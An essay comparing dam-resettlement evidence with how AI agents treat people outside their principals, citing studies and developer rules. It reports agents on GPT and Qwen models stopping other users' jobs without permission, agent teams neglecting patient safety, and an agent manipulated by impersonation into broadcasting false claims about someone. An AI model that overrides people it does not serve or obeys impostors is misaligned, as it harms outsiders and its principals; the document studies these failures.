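"Capacity" here means enough trained people and a working organisation. The project authority is the body that builds and runs the dam, such as a state power company.

The groups are small, but chance is a poor explanation for the gap between sole and shared responsibility. If the arrangement made no difference, all five good outcomes among these 26 dams would fall in the smaller group less than once in a thousand tries. The result is weaker evidence about dams in general, because Scudder counted ten good outcomes in these comparisons, and the other five happened under different arrangements or at dams whose arrangement he could not classify.

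The direction of cause and effect is much harder to establish. A power company whose resettlement is going badly may call in provincial departments, and the dam then counts as a case of shared responsibility. Similarly, a budget that looked sufficient when people moved looks inadequate ten years later if the new fields proved infertile and somebody had to pay for food relief. Scudder also knew how each case had ended when he judged its capacity and funding, and it is hard to read about a disaster and conclude that the agency in charge was competent.

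The size of a project could produce the same pattern even if dividing the work among departments had no direct effect. A reservoir that displaces 80,000 people covers several districts, so it needs more departments, staff and money than one that displaces 800. It is also harder to manage, however the government divides the work.

The rows of the table also overlap. If Scudder judged capacity and funds at the same 44 dams, at least eight dams lacked both. The true number is probably higher, because poor governments tend to be short of trained staff as well as money. The apparently separate causes could be signs of one weak government. On the same assumption, the 17 dams without a major lack of capacity included ten successes and seven failures, so capacity would be nearly necessary for success but far from sufficient.

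Scudder also listed a lack of political will among the causes, and the Bank's evaluators in 1993 ranked government commitment above every other factor. Commitment probably does matter, since a committed government can hire staff and find money. But it explains little if people infer it from the outcome. To be useful, it has to be something people can check beforehand, such as whether the government has already set aside the land and passed the necessary law.

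China doesn't fit a simple rule against sharing the work, because local officials planned much of the successful resettlement at Shuikou. The World Bank's evaluators attributed China's success to political will and to decades of experience in allocating jobs and planning incomes, which agencies elsewhere lacked. Perhaps several bodies can share the work as long as one of them is accountable for the result and can make the others act. This explanation fits both Shuikou and Scudder's figures, although his data cannot confirm it.

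Giving the whole duty to the project authority is also risky, because the authority wants the reservoir full and gains nothing from a delay. Its advantage may be that it controls the budget and the construction schedule, so it can solve a problem without asking another ministry, and that it cannot blame anyone else. Resettlement still ended badly at three of the eight dams where the authority had sole responsibility.

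### What AI developers tell their models about outsiders

AI companies also write rules about people outside their models' objectives, and they have one advantage over the World Bank, which is that they train the models that have to carry out the rules. The Bank could only lend to a ministry and hope that it followed the policy.

In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its model Claude. The company distinguishes between principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, and those whose interests Claude should take into account, including third parties. Claude must not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. If it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing them.

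Most of this protection depends on Claude's judgement. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. A few prohibitions are absolute, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. In other cases, Claude can object or refuse when an instruction would harm an outsider too much. Anthropic puts many limits on Claude intervening uninvited to prevent harms that other people cause.

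OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation, means that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what they value. The boundaries and harm minimisation matter more to outsiders than faithfulness does, because outsiders are by definition not the people giving the instructions.

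Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, it ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

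Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to cut a building's heating bill, and the cheapest way is to turn off the boilers on winter nights. The tenants are the outsiders here. Under Anthropic's rules, the agent should notice that some tenants may be old or ill and that none of them agreed, and it can refuse. Under OpenAI's, the landlord's instruction counts heavily, and unless a firm boundary applies, the tenants depend on how the model weighs harm to them against that instruction. Microsoft's emphasis on human control lets the landlord stop the agent at any time but gives the tenants no such power. Kariba was under human control from beginning to end, but such control protects outsiders only if the people who hold it care about them or have to answer to them.

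Anthropic's commitment to outsiders is the most explicit of the three, but it leaves much to the model's discretion. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model uses that discretion well, just as the value of ESS5 depends on what happens to families after they move.

### When several agents share the job

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models working in a group still protect other people. In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that reads intensive-care patients' records and decides whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patients are the outsiders here. The agents had a safety goal, to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases, and a business goal, to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

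No program could both catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which pushed the average cost to at least $1,445. Keeping to $1,000 meant treating no more than 14, so even a perfect program would miss half of the cases. The agents had to decide how far to favour the patients over the budget.

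A single agent's programs caught far more sepsis cases than a team's, at least with the stronger models. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent, a difference of about 16 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for two weaker models. Because the two goals conflict, catching fewer cases generally produced a saving.

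Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, though results were uneven on two of the models. The only reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification, which the manager drew up before dividing the work and gave to everyone.

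They tested diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else, as the explanation. A single agent usually ran the finished program on real data, saw that it was sending sick people home and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these things less often. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The written specification did not lead to more testing, but it apparently made each programmer more cautious.

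A Claude model labelled the behaviour in the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, a weakness this analysis shares with Scudder's. The model had to quote evidence for every label, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. In a second task, involving a program that recommends news articles and should avoid misinformation, teams again did worse, but diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

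A third task comes closest to testing a developer's own rules. Teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made harmless requests while others wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. Another Claude model scored the proposals on eight ethical criteria from Anthropic's constitution. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower than a single agent, but they scored higher than the single agent when an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command was added. Most newer models showed smaller gaps. The result may not carry over to other companies' models, because the criteria and all the models, including the judge, came from Anthropic.

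This closely resembles Scudder's finding that outsiders were protected badly when the work belonged to everyone, and better when one party had a clear duty and enough authority. Srinivasan and colleagues could also assign the arrangement themselves and run most versions about 30 times, which nobody can do with dams. A failing project therefore could not have caused responsibility to be shared. Their agents had no rival budgets or ministers to please, so diffusion of responsibility can do harm even where nobody has a conflict of interest. This doesn't show that diffusion is what went wrong in Scudder's 18 cases, where departments probably did have such conflicts.

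*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined what happens when users with conflicting interests each have a separate agent and the agents must share something scarce. Each user was one agent's principal and an outsider to all the others. The study compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, researchers' agents drew on a common computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator. Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

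An extra agent that led the team improved the result at every team size, even if it could only give advice. This resembles Scudder's finding, but in the other settings better instructions could replace a leader. When four agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead once every agent knew the order of priority. At a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone with a routine appointment, better instructions alone raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent with a coordinator. Success required a new appointment for the person who had been moved, so the instructions protected an outsider without anyone in charge. But they were specific instructions, to book an urgent patient that day and to finish the booking before ending the call, which makes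 them more like a timetable and a budget than a promise to restore living standards.

The computing experiment also shows the risk of measuring success by a group's total. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut down other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An evaluator who looked only at the total would therefore reward agents for overriding the people they did not serve. The balance sheets used to approve dams have the same weakness.

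A lead made almost no difference in the last setting, where personal assistants placed a group order or booked a trip and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong and let only a lead complete them. With Opus 5, the agents respected the request in 47 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without any change. The request had usually been sent, but the agent placing the order had often not yet read it. When the software blocked the order until that agent had read all its messages, the figure rose to 73 per cent.

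## Finding and counting everyone affected

An agency with clear duties and enough money still has to know whom to protect. Dam planners usually began with a list that was much too short, and it tended to leave out people who had no documents to prove their losses and people who lived outside the reservoir site. A list of the people an AI system affects would probably have similar gaps, and a household survey could not fill them.

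### From a map to a list

Surveyors begin by mapping the land that a project will take or change. For a dam, this means everything below the planned waterline, plus the sites of canals, roads, quarries and power lines. Enumerators then visit every household in the mapped area for a census, recording who lives there, what they own or use and how they make a living. The agency also announces a cut-off date, usually around the time of the census, and people who move in later have no claim. Finally, it draws up a table of entitlements listing what it owes for each kind of loss, such as a new field for a lost one or a season's wages for a labourer.

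Agencies set a cut-off date because the promise of compensation attracts newcomers. Without one, a speculator could put up fifty huts on the reservoir site and claim fifty houses. But agencies may then suspect people the enumerators missed of having arrived after the date. A herder who uses the valley only in the dry season, for example, may be away on census day. Under ESS5, the World Bank's current resettlement standard, borrowers must therefore consider the claims of absent seasonal users and publicise the date throughout the area.

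A census also goes out of date, so a long delay calls for a new one. The developers of the Yacyretá dam, on the border between Argentina and Paraguay, took 20 years to resettle just over 30 per cent of the displaced people, according to the World Commission on Dams. In that time, a population of 1,000 growing by 2 per cent a year reaches almost 1,500. Children whom the enumerators listed with their parents now have their own households and need somewhere to live, whatever the cut-off date.

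People missing from the list of those affected have no promise of compensation to appeal to, but even people on the list may not receive what they were promised. Officials at Tarbela in Pakistan counted 96,000 displaced people and judged two-thirds of them eligible for farmland. About 20,000 of the eligible people never received any, because the province of Sindh supplied less land than it had promised.

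### How short the first lists were

For nine dams in his survey, Scudder compared the first estimate of the number of displaced people with a later one. The first estimates totalled 73,638 people, which was 52 per cent of the later total of 140,541.

Other comparisons give smaller errors. The World Bank's 1994 review, *Resettlement and development*, covered the Bank's projects with resettlement between 1986 and 1993. The number of people to be resettled was 47 per cent higher than the estimate at appraisal, when staff examine a project before the Bank lends. In the World Commission on Dams' own survey, projects resettled 35 per cent more people than planned. The first estimates therefore included 68 per cent of the people in the Bank's review and 74 per cent in the Commission's survey, calculated in the same way as Scudder's figure.

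The three figures are not strictly comparable. The Bank's figure covers all kinds of project, although large dams accounted for 63 per cent of the displacement. The Commission regarded its figure as a minimum because campaign groups that reviewed the data disputed many of the final numbers.

Population growth, rather than bad counting, probably explains some of the difference. But at 2 per cent a year, growth alone would take more than 19 years to produce the Bank's 47 per cent and over 30 years to produce the gap at Scudder's nine dams. Unless those projects were extraordinarily slow, most of the error must have had other causes.

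Estimates of the number of families affected by India's Sardar Sarovar dam rose for two decades. A tribunal put the number at 6,147 in 1979. A World Bank mission estimated 12,000 in 1987, the project authorities said 27,000 in 1991, and by 2000 the three state governments involved had reached 41,000, or about 205,000 people. The number of families had risen nearly sevenfold since 1979, and the surveys were still incomplete.

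International Rivers describes an even larger error, from the 33,000 people the Bank assumed when it approved the project to 350,000. The larger number apparently includes people displaced by the canals, of whom the Commission counted at least 157,000. The difference therefore reflects both a miscount of people in the reservoir area and a decision to count only there. That decision was also a mistake, because an irrigation dam needs canals to deliver its water.

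### Whom the census misses

People without legal papers are easy to miss, even when they live on the reservoir site. At the Kao Laem dam in Thailand, a fifth of the displaced people were Karen, an ethnic minority. Officials considered them ineligible for resettlement because they lacked residence permits. People who use common land are also easy to miss. If enumerators record each asset under its owner's name, they list a forest as government property and record no loss for the families who gather firewood and graze goats there.

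Other people are missing from the count because they live outside the mapped area. At Sardar Sarovar, the official count excluded families whom the authorities had moved to create a wildlife sanctuary. It also excluded people who had to make room for those displaced by the dam, an extreme version of what can happen to a host population. Hosts are especially easy to overlook because officials may not choose the resettlement sites until after the census.

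Even a small reservoir can displace people, so the search for them is still necessary. In the Commission's survey, 26 per cent of dams with reservoirs under one square kilometre had displaced people, compared with 82 per cent of those with reservoirs over 100 square kilometres.

At the Pak Mun dam in Thailand, the number of households recognized as affected kept growing after construction began. In 1991, when work started, officials counted 241 families to be displaced. By the time construction ended, they had to relocate another 1,459 households. After long protests, the government admitted that the dam had damaged fishing, and by March 2000 it had paid interim compensation to 6,204 households for income lost during construction.

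Protest also helped get people counted at Sardar Sarovar, where serious efforts to survey the villages followed years of campaigning by those affected. Correcting a count this way is better than not correcting it, but it favours groups that can organise. Scattered fishermen who each lose a third of their catch may never be counted.

### People downstream

The Urrá 1 dam in Colombia displaced 12,000 people, but it severely affected more than 60,000 fishermen on the lower river. Below the Manantali dam on the Senegal River, between 500,000 and 800,000 people lost access to floodplains that had provided some or most of their living.

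River Resource Hub's *The Forgotten Downstream Victims of Large Dams*, by the campaigner Peter Bosshard, explains how Richter and colleagues reached their worldwide estimate of 472 million people. They took the world's 7,000 largest dams, identified the rivers on which these dams store at least a tenth of a year's flow, and estimated how many people the changed flow had probably harmed. Minard (2010), in *Dams Cutting Off 400 Million People From Food and Income*, adds that they counted people within 10 kilometres and left out urban populations, who were less likely to depend on farming and fishing by the river. Minard measures the 10 kilometres from the dams, but the study's own summary refers to people living along affected stretches of river. A band along the river makes more sense, given how far the damage spreads.

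This method will include some people who lost nothing, such as a village shopkeeper or a farmer whose fields the dam now irrigates. Duflo and Pande estimated that Indian dams slightly reduced poverty in the districts downstream, which is relevant because some 400 million of the 472 million people live in Asia. The method also misses people on rivers with less storage and people who live further from the bank. After comparing their total with individual case studies, the researchers concluded that it was probably too low, and Richter thought the real number was 500 to 800 million. The 472 million is a reasonable estimate of how many people somebody should have checked for harm.

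Totals can also hide the people harmed downstream. After the Tucuruí dam in Brazil closed off the river, the downstream fish catch fell by 60 per cent, according to River Resource Hub. But the World Commission on Dams found that a new reservoir fishery grew so much that the whole area's catch eventually tripled. An official who counted only tonnes of fish would see a success, though many of the people catching them were probably not those who had lost their living below the dam.

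It can also be hard to say which project harmed a person downstream. On the Indus in Pakistan, 22 dams and barrages divert so much water that only 21 per cent of the historical dry-season flow reaches the delta, and the sea has advanced over farmland. Bosshard reports that people who lost their homes this way could claim nothing under Pakistan's laws or the World Bank's safeguards. Even a careful census for one of those dams might leave them out, because that dam alone did not cause the damage.

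Planners got better at predicting damage to rivers. In the Commission's survey, the share of ecosystem effects that nobody had anticipated fell from 83 per cent for dams built before 1950 to 36 per cent for those built in the 1990s, though the earliest group included only 3 dams and the latest only 12. Even when planners predict that a fishery will shrink, they may not find out who fishes there.

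### What a low count saves

If planners undercount the households affected, they will budget too little to compensate them. Suppose a planner sets aside $5 million for 1,000 households, or $5,000 each. If the true number is 47 per cent higher, the same money provides $3,400 each, and with an error as large as the one at Scudder's nine dams, it provides about $2,600. In practice, the shortage may fall unevenly, with the families paid first getting the full amount and those paid last getting nothing.

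Undercounting is probably one reason inadequate funds were so common at the dams Scudder judged to have ended badly. Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank admits serious flaws in resettlement policy* (2015) reports that the World Bank's 2014 internal review also found that governments lacked the funding to meet the Bank's resettlement requirements. That could have happened even with perfect counts, since a poor government may know what it owes and be unable to pay.

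A low count of displaced people helps everyone who wants the dam approved, because it makes resettlement look cheaper and the project more profitable. Even a planner who gives displaced people's losses full weight will underestimate the total if the count is too low. By the time the real number emerges, the dam may be half built and too expensive to abandon.

The initial assessments in the Commission's case studies all left people out, by between 2,000 and 40,000. If the errors were random, planners would have overestimated about as often as they underestimated. This pattern doesn't prove deceit, because narrow definitions and population growth can make even an honest official's count too low.

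Other people have an interest in a high number, including campaigners and residents who hope for an extra payment. The best protection against both biases is to have someone who gains nothing from the result do the count, and to publish the definition of "affected" before counting starts.

### How AI assistants reach people who do not use them

An AI assistant usually has no mapped area, so its developer may not notice that it affects anyone except the user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were organised around one user but came to involve other people. It identifies 118 distinct risks, 94 of which the original studies supported with their own evidence, such as experiments or interviews.

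An AI assistant can affect people other than its user through stored information. A user's mailbox contains messages from friends and colleagues, who never agreed to let an assistant read what they wrote. An assistant with access to email, calendars and documents can combine details to infer something sensitive about one of these people that isn't in any single message.

Assistants with microphones or cameras also pick up anyone nearby. A note-taking assistant records everyone at a meeting, and a headset used for work sends images of the people in the room to an AI model. In some tests, an assistant treated a bystander's remark as an instruction from its user and changed what it was doing.

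An assistant can also affect other people by acting for its user. It may negotiate with a seller, or take up the time of a dozen colleagues by asking them for information. In one case, someone impersonated an agent's user and got the agent to broadcast false claims about another person.

The review's categories make outsiders look rarer than they are. Chen and colleagues sorted people into 123 roles and classed only 23 as indirect. But their "direct" group included 41 roles in which people received messages from an assistant or dealt with it as the other party in a conversation. Most of these people neither operate the assistant nor have it working for them, so they are outsiders too. Counting these roles raises the total to as many as 64 of 123, just over half.

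These numbers describe what researchers have studied, so they don't measure how often such harm happens. The review also included only studies that reported an identifiable risk. The routes to harm it describes mostly begin with contact between the assistant and the person, through data, a sensor or a message. Someone who loses a job because of an agent's decision in another company may not appear in the agent's records, which puts them in much the same position as people who live downstream of a dam.

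The people in the review had little protection. Researchers had built or tested responses to 32 of the 118 risks, such as filtering out other people's voices or cropping camera images before uploading them. They had only proposed responses to another 70, and the remaining 16 had no recorded response.

### One instruction and the people it reaches

Suppose a company that washes hospital linen tells an AI agent to cut the company's running costs by a tenth. The company is the principal, and the finance director who types the instruction is the user. The agent can read company email, change shifts, negotiate with suppliers and move work between the company's two sites. It moves the night work to the newer site, buys a cheaper detergent and cancels a contract with a cleaning agency.

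| Outsiders | How the agent affects them | Who could list them |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at the older site | They lose night shifts | The company |
| A worker's sick child | The agent reads about the illness in an email | Nobody, though the email names the child |
| Workers at the newer site | They have to share machines and shifts | The company |
| Agency cleaners | They lose the work | The agency |
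| The supplier's sales manager | The agent bargains with him | The company |
| The supplier's factory workers | A lower price may cost them overtime | The supplier |
| Hospital patients | They sleep on sheets washed in the new detergent | The hospitals, in confidence |
| Neighbours of the newer site | Lorries now leave at four in the morning | The local council |
| People who fish below the waste pipe | The detergent changes what the laundry discharges | Nobody |

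The company could fully list only three of these nine groups from its own records. The cleaners are like landless labourers because the company has no contract with them personally. The workers at the newer site are like a host population. Some of them may welcome the extra shifts, so being affected doesn't always mean being harmed.

The table could also include the cleaners' landlords and the supplier's competitors. Any stopping point will be somewhat arbitrary, but it should depend on how large the effect is likely to be, not on whether the company already has the person's name.

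### What could replace a census

A household census works, as far as it does, because families stay in one place and the reservoir floods their land only once. The people AI systems affect are harder to count because they are so numerous and change so often. Those affected by a navigation app change every evening. An agent used by thousands of companies would need a separate list for each company, and the lists would be out of date within a week. A register of names would also be intrusive, since the developer would have to collect data on people who have never dealt with the developer. Chen and colleagues warn of this problem even for much smaller records that track whose information an assistant is using.

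This objection rules out listing every affected person by name, but a company can still work out which kinds of people are affected. Richter and colleagues reached their figure of 472 million people without a census by starting from how a dam does harm. For an AI agent, the equivalent starting point is its permissions. An agent can put the cleaners out of work by cancelling their contract only if it has permission to cancel contracts. Before deployment, the company could list the kinds of people each permission might affect and roughly how many there are, then update the list whenever it grants a new permission.

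The EU's AI Act already requires some organisations that deploy high-risk systems to consider which categories of people their use is likely to affect. Chen and colleagues argue that broad categories miss changes that happen during a task. For example, a coworker may supply a piece of information and then be harmed by its disclosure. An agent could therefore also log, for each action with serious consequences, whose information or resources it used and what kind of person the result would affect. The log can often omit names.

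The company could then contact a random sample from each group and ask what happened to them. For groups that nobody can list, such as the people fishing below the waste pipe, it would need to give people a public way to come forward. A cut-off date that limits claims to people already present makes little sense here, because the effects continue and there is no site for speculators to move into. Evidence of the effect would be a better test of a claim.

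These steps will still miss people, so the budget should include a reserve for them. First lists for dams contained between half and three-quarters of the people eventually counted, which would justify a reserve of 35 to 90 per cent above the first estimate. Whether AI systems need a larger or smaller reserve is unknown. To find out, companies would have to record how many outsiders they expected to affect and compare that number with a later count, as Scudder did for his nine dams.

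## Changing the design and asking consent before the decision

A family that the census takers missed loses nothing if the reservoir doesn't reach its fields. This is one reason the World Bank's policies and the World Commission on Dams both prioritize avoiding displacement over compensating for it. Planners can choose another site, build a lower wall, protect villages with dykes or meet the need without a dam. Yet Scudder found that such options had shaped the design of only 5 of the 50 dams he studied.

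That figure probably understates how often planners avoid displacement, because a survey of finished dams leaves out those that governments dropped. Still, it suggests that once governments had decided to build a dam, they seldom changed the design for the sake of the people it would displace.

### What a few metres are worth

If a valley floor rises by one metre per kilometre, lowering the waterline by five metres shortens the reservoir by five kilometres. The share of power lost depends on how far the water falls, because power is proportional to the flow multiplied by the drop. At the same flow, lowering the waterline by five metres reduces power by 5 per cent if the original drop was 100 metres, and by 25 per cent if it was 20 metres. A lower reservoir also stores less water for the dry season, so the actual loss is usually larger.

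Suppose the top five metres of a planned dam would earn $10 million a year and displace 15,000 people. Building the dam five metres lower would cost about $670 a year for each person who could stay. A planner who compares only the full dam with no dam never calculates that figure, and the 15,000 people have no chance to argue about it.

At Pak Mun in Thailand, planners moved the dam site upstream and lowered the water level by about five metres. The first design would have displaced about 20,000 people. The number of households to be moved under the new design later grew to 1,700, or perhaps 8,000 people, but this was still less than half the original figure. The lower dam still blocked the river, though, and its reservoir covered more than 50 rapids where fish had fed and bred. The World Commission on Dams estimated that the catch upstream fell by 60 to 80 per cent. The redesign protected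 houses much better than it protected fishing, so Thailand later had to pay thousands of households for lost income.

An early plan for the Alta River in northern Norway would have flooded Máze, a village of the indigenous Sámi people. The authorities dropped that part of the plan in 1973, and Norway's parliament approved a smaller scheme in 1978. Sámi herders still objected to the effect on reindeer, and salmon declined in the stretch below the power station. In January 1981 about 600 police removed protesters from the construction site. The dam went ahead, but the conflict helped bring about an elected Sámi Parliament, which opened in 1989.

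Lowering the dam slightly would not have saved Pantabangan, a town in the Philippines that a reservoir covered in the 1970s. About 13,000 people had to move, many to slopes where the farming was poor. When drought exposed the town's ruins in 2024, the lake was nearly 50 metres below its normal high level. Saving the town would have required a much smaller dam, another site or no dam.

Dykes can protect a place without lowering the whole reservoir, but someone has to decide which places get them. When the US Army Corps of Engineers built the Garrison Dam on the Missouri River, it altered the project to protect the mostly white town of Williston. It did nothing comparable for the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara, whose reservation lay on the valley floor. The tribes had offered another dam site on their land for free, but the Corps rejected it because the reservoir there would have held too little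 water.

People disagree about whether better protection would have made dams unaffordable. In 1996 the World Bank's evaluators reviewed 50 large dams and concluded that the cost of reducing social and environmental harm would not have made them uneconomic. Campaigners accused the review of favouring dams. If they were right, the evaluators had a reason to understate that cost.

Planners make their most important choice, which site to use, long before they design the dam. Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organisation, describes how experts estimate a country's demand and then rank possible sites on a chart with technical and economic merit on one axis and social and environmental merit on the other. The ranking therefore takes displacement into account while planners still have several sites to choose from. They consult local communities, but most participation takes place at national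 level. By the time a village can discuss its own dam, the experts may have ruled out the alternatives that would have spared it.

### The World Commission on Dams' approach

The Commission wanted planners to start from a need, such as more electricity for a city, rather than from a dam. They would first identify everyone with rights at stake, including customary rights to land and water, and everyone who would bear a risk. Developers usually choose their risks and expect to profit from them, whereas a dam imposes risk on the families living below it. The Commission argued that people facing either kind of risk should be included in the negotiation.

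Planners would then compare all the options for meeting the need, from repairing leaky canals to building a dam, and give social and environmental effects the same weight as cost. If a dam was still the best option, the developer would negotiate binding agreements with the people it would affect. Indigenous and tribal peoples would have the right to free, prior and informed consent, meaning agreement given without pressure, before the decision and with adequate information. For everyone else, the Commission asked for "demonstrable public acceptance". It set out these proposals in 26 guidelines.

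The World Commission on Dams tried to follow its own advice. Four of its twelve members came from civil society and two from the dam industry. It reports that 1,400 people from 59 countries took part in its regional meetings and that it received 947 submissions. International Water Power's *Beyond the data* (2026) describes research by Christopher Schulz and William Adams, which drew on the insights of 91 participants. The two sides did not trust each other, but both could agree to call for evidence. Testimony from affected people also made some participants more receptive to facts that went against their views.

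But India and China, which account for most of the people displaced by dams, had distanced themselves from the process or left it. India refused to host the Commission's first public consultation, which moved to Sri Lanka. The Chinese member resigned in January 2000 after taking little part, and her government cut its ties with the Commission. A consensus without these governments could do little for the people displaced in their countries.

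### How builders and governments received it

Organisations of affected people and campaign groups urged governments and lenders to adopt the guidelines. Medha Patkar, the best-known opponent of dams on the Commission, signed the report but added a separate comment. Many engineers and officials thought the report focused too much on the harm and neglected the benefits. An Indian critic called its data selective and its conclusions biased. The World Bank used the guidelines as a reference but did not bind itself to them. In 2004 the European Union went further and required large hydropower projects to respect the Commission's criteria if they sold credits into its carbon market.

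The charge of bias is partly justified. Large dams do supply food and power, and the people who testified at hearings were more likely to have suffered from a dam than to have benefited from one without noticing. But the Commission's findings on displaced people do not depend on those hearings, since Scudder's survey and the World Bank's own reviews reached similar conclusions.

Builders and governments also objected that the guidelines gave small groups a veto, so a few hundred people in one valley could deny electricity to millions. Most affected people would not have had a veto under the proposal. If negotiation failed, the Commission suggested mediation or arbitration, and if that failed too, the state could decide, subject to review by a court. The objection is more accurate for indigenous peoples, because a right to consent includes a right to refuse. Supporters of this stronger right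 can argue that governments have repeatedly taken land from these peoples without their consent, though opponents can reply that poor city dwellers without electricity have claims too. The Commission did not settle this conflict, and its report was only advisory.

### Consultation, negotiation and consent

In a consultation, the agency asks people what they think and then decides. In a negotiation, it needs something from them, so they can demand something in return. If the project requires their consent, they can stop it from going ahead in that form by refusing. Agencies often use the three words loosely, and the easiest way to tell which one an agency means is to ask what happens if people refuse.

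Nobody consulted the villagers affected by the Hasdeo Bango dam in central India or told them about the project in advance. The reservoir submerged all or part of 59 villages with 2,721 families, 85 per cent of them tribal people or Dalits, the group ranked lowest in the caste system.

The Garrison Dam shows how an agency can get a signed contract without consent to the project. In 1948 the tribal chairman, George Gillette, wept at the ceremony where the US government bought 155,000 acres of the reservation. Construction had already begun, and his council expected to lose the land whether or not it signed, so its signature showed agreement to the price but not to the dam.

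Accountability Counsel (2025), which supports communities harmed by internationally financed projects, describes four more recent hydropower projects in Nepal. In some cases, compensation and a share of the benefits again served as a substitute for consent. A leader of the Bhote community, which the Arun project threatened with displacement and the loss of sacred sites, said that compensation was nothing next to ancestral property and added, "Money is nothing." Accountability Counsel works for communities like this one, so it probably hears more from opponents than from people who wanted the payments. Even so, offering people money does not show that they agreed to the dam if nobody asked them.

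The James Bay project in northern Quebec came closer to a real negotiation. The provincial government announced it in 1971 without asking the Cree and Inuit who lived there. They went to court, and in November 1973 a judge ordered construction to stop. An appeal court lifted the order about a week later, but the Cree and Inuit's legal claim to the land was still unresolved, and the government wanted it settled. The agreement that both peoples signed in 1975 gave them C$225 million, exclusive use of some land, hunting rights over a much larger area and an income for families who lived by hunting. In return they gave up their wider claims to the territory.

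The project was already going ahead while they bargained, so they could influence its terms but probably could not have stopped it. Their consent was also less informed than it looked, because nobody had warned them before they signed that flooded soil releases mercury in a form that builds up in fish. By the 1980s, many people in the Cree town of Chisasibi had unsafe levels of mercury in their bodies.

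The Cree later became strong enough to refuse. Their campaign helped persuade Quebec to shelve another large scheme, on the Great Whale River, in 1994. When Quebec wanted to divert the Rupert River, it offered the Cree about C$3.5 billion over 50 years and abandoned a larger scheme. Cree voters approved the deal in 2002, though some Cree still opposed the diversion. The offer was much better than the one in 1975, but the right to refuse may not be the only reason, because by then the Cree also had lawyers, money and allies abroad.

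Scudder's survey scored each dam for how far displaced people had taken part, and the average was 11.0 where resettlement ended well and 7.0 where it ended badly. The difference is sizeable, but it does not prove that participation caused the better outcomes. A capable government may both hold proper meetings and provide good land. People may also stop attending meetings once a project begins to fail them, so a bad outcome could lower the participation score. Hindsight may also have influenced these scores, as it may have influenced Scudder's judgements of capacity and funding. The James Bay case suggests that one way participation could work is by changing what people receive, and meetings without that power may do very little.

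### The dispute over World Bank hydropower

Nepal had long promoted hydropower as central to its growth, according to The New Indian Express's *Nepal's hydropower ambitions face climate reality check* (2026). On 26 August 2026, an avalanche of rock and ice in the Himalayas sent a flood through valleys in Nepal and Tibet. By late September, Nepal's government had recorded 1,450 deaths and 5,285 people missing. About 500 of the missing worked on Upper Trishuli-1, a $650 million hydropower project financed by lenders led by the World Bank Group.

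These figures come from International Rivers' *The 2026 Nepal Tragedy and the Urgent Need to Halt High-Risk Hydropower* (2026), a letter to the Bank dated 12 October. It demands a moratorium on financing all large hydropower projects, and chains of dams on one river, until independent reviewers have assessed the risks for whole river basins. It also calls for a permanent ban on financing large dams in dangerous mountain valleys, starting with the Himalayas and neighbouring ranges. Elsewhere, the Bank would have to study cheaper and safer alternatives before approving any dam, and release no money until every safeguard document was final. International Rivers' *After Nepal's deadliest flood, civil society calls on World Bank to stop* (2026) reports 122 supporting organisations from 38 countries.

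The letter calls the disaster entirely foreseeable. Campaigners had warned in 2017 about earthquakes and about lakes that form behind glacial debris and can burst. The Bank's International Finance Corporation concluded in 2018 that the risk from such lakes was low. In May 2025 a panel of experts recommended a new climate assessment, but nobody had done one by the time of the letter.

These warnings are damning about how the lenders handled risk, but they do not quite show that a better study would have predicted this flood, because it began with an avalanche rather than a bursting lake. The collapse of icy slopes was not new to the region, although Pandey's Nepali Times column, *After the deluge*, treats it as a new category of hazard for Nepal's engineers. In February 2021, a rock and ice avalanche in Chamoli, India, destroyed two hydropower projects and left more than 200 people dead or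 missing. After that, anyone assessing a steep Himalayan valley had good reason to consider this hazard.

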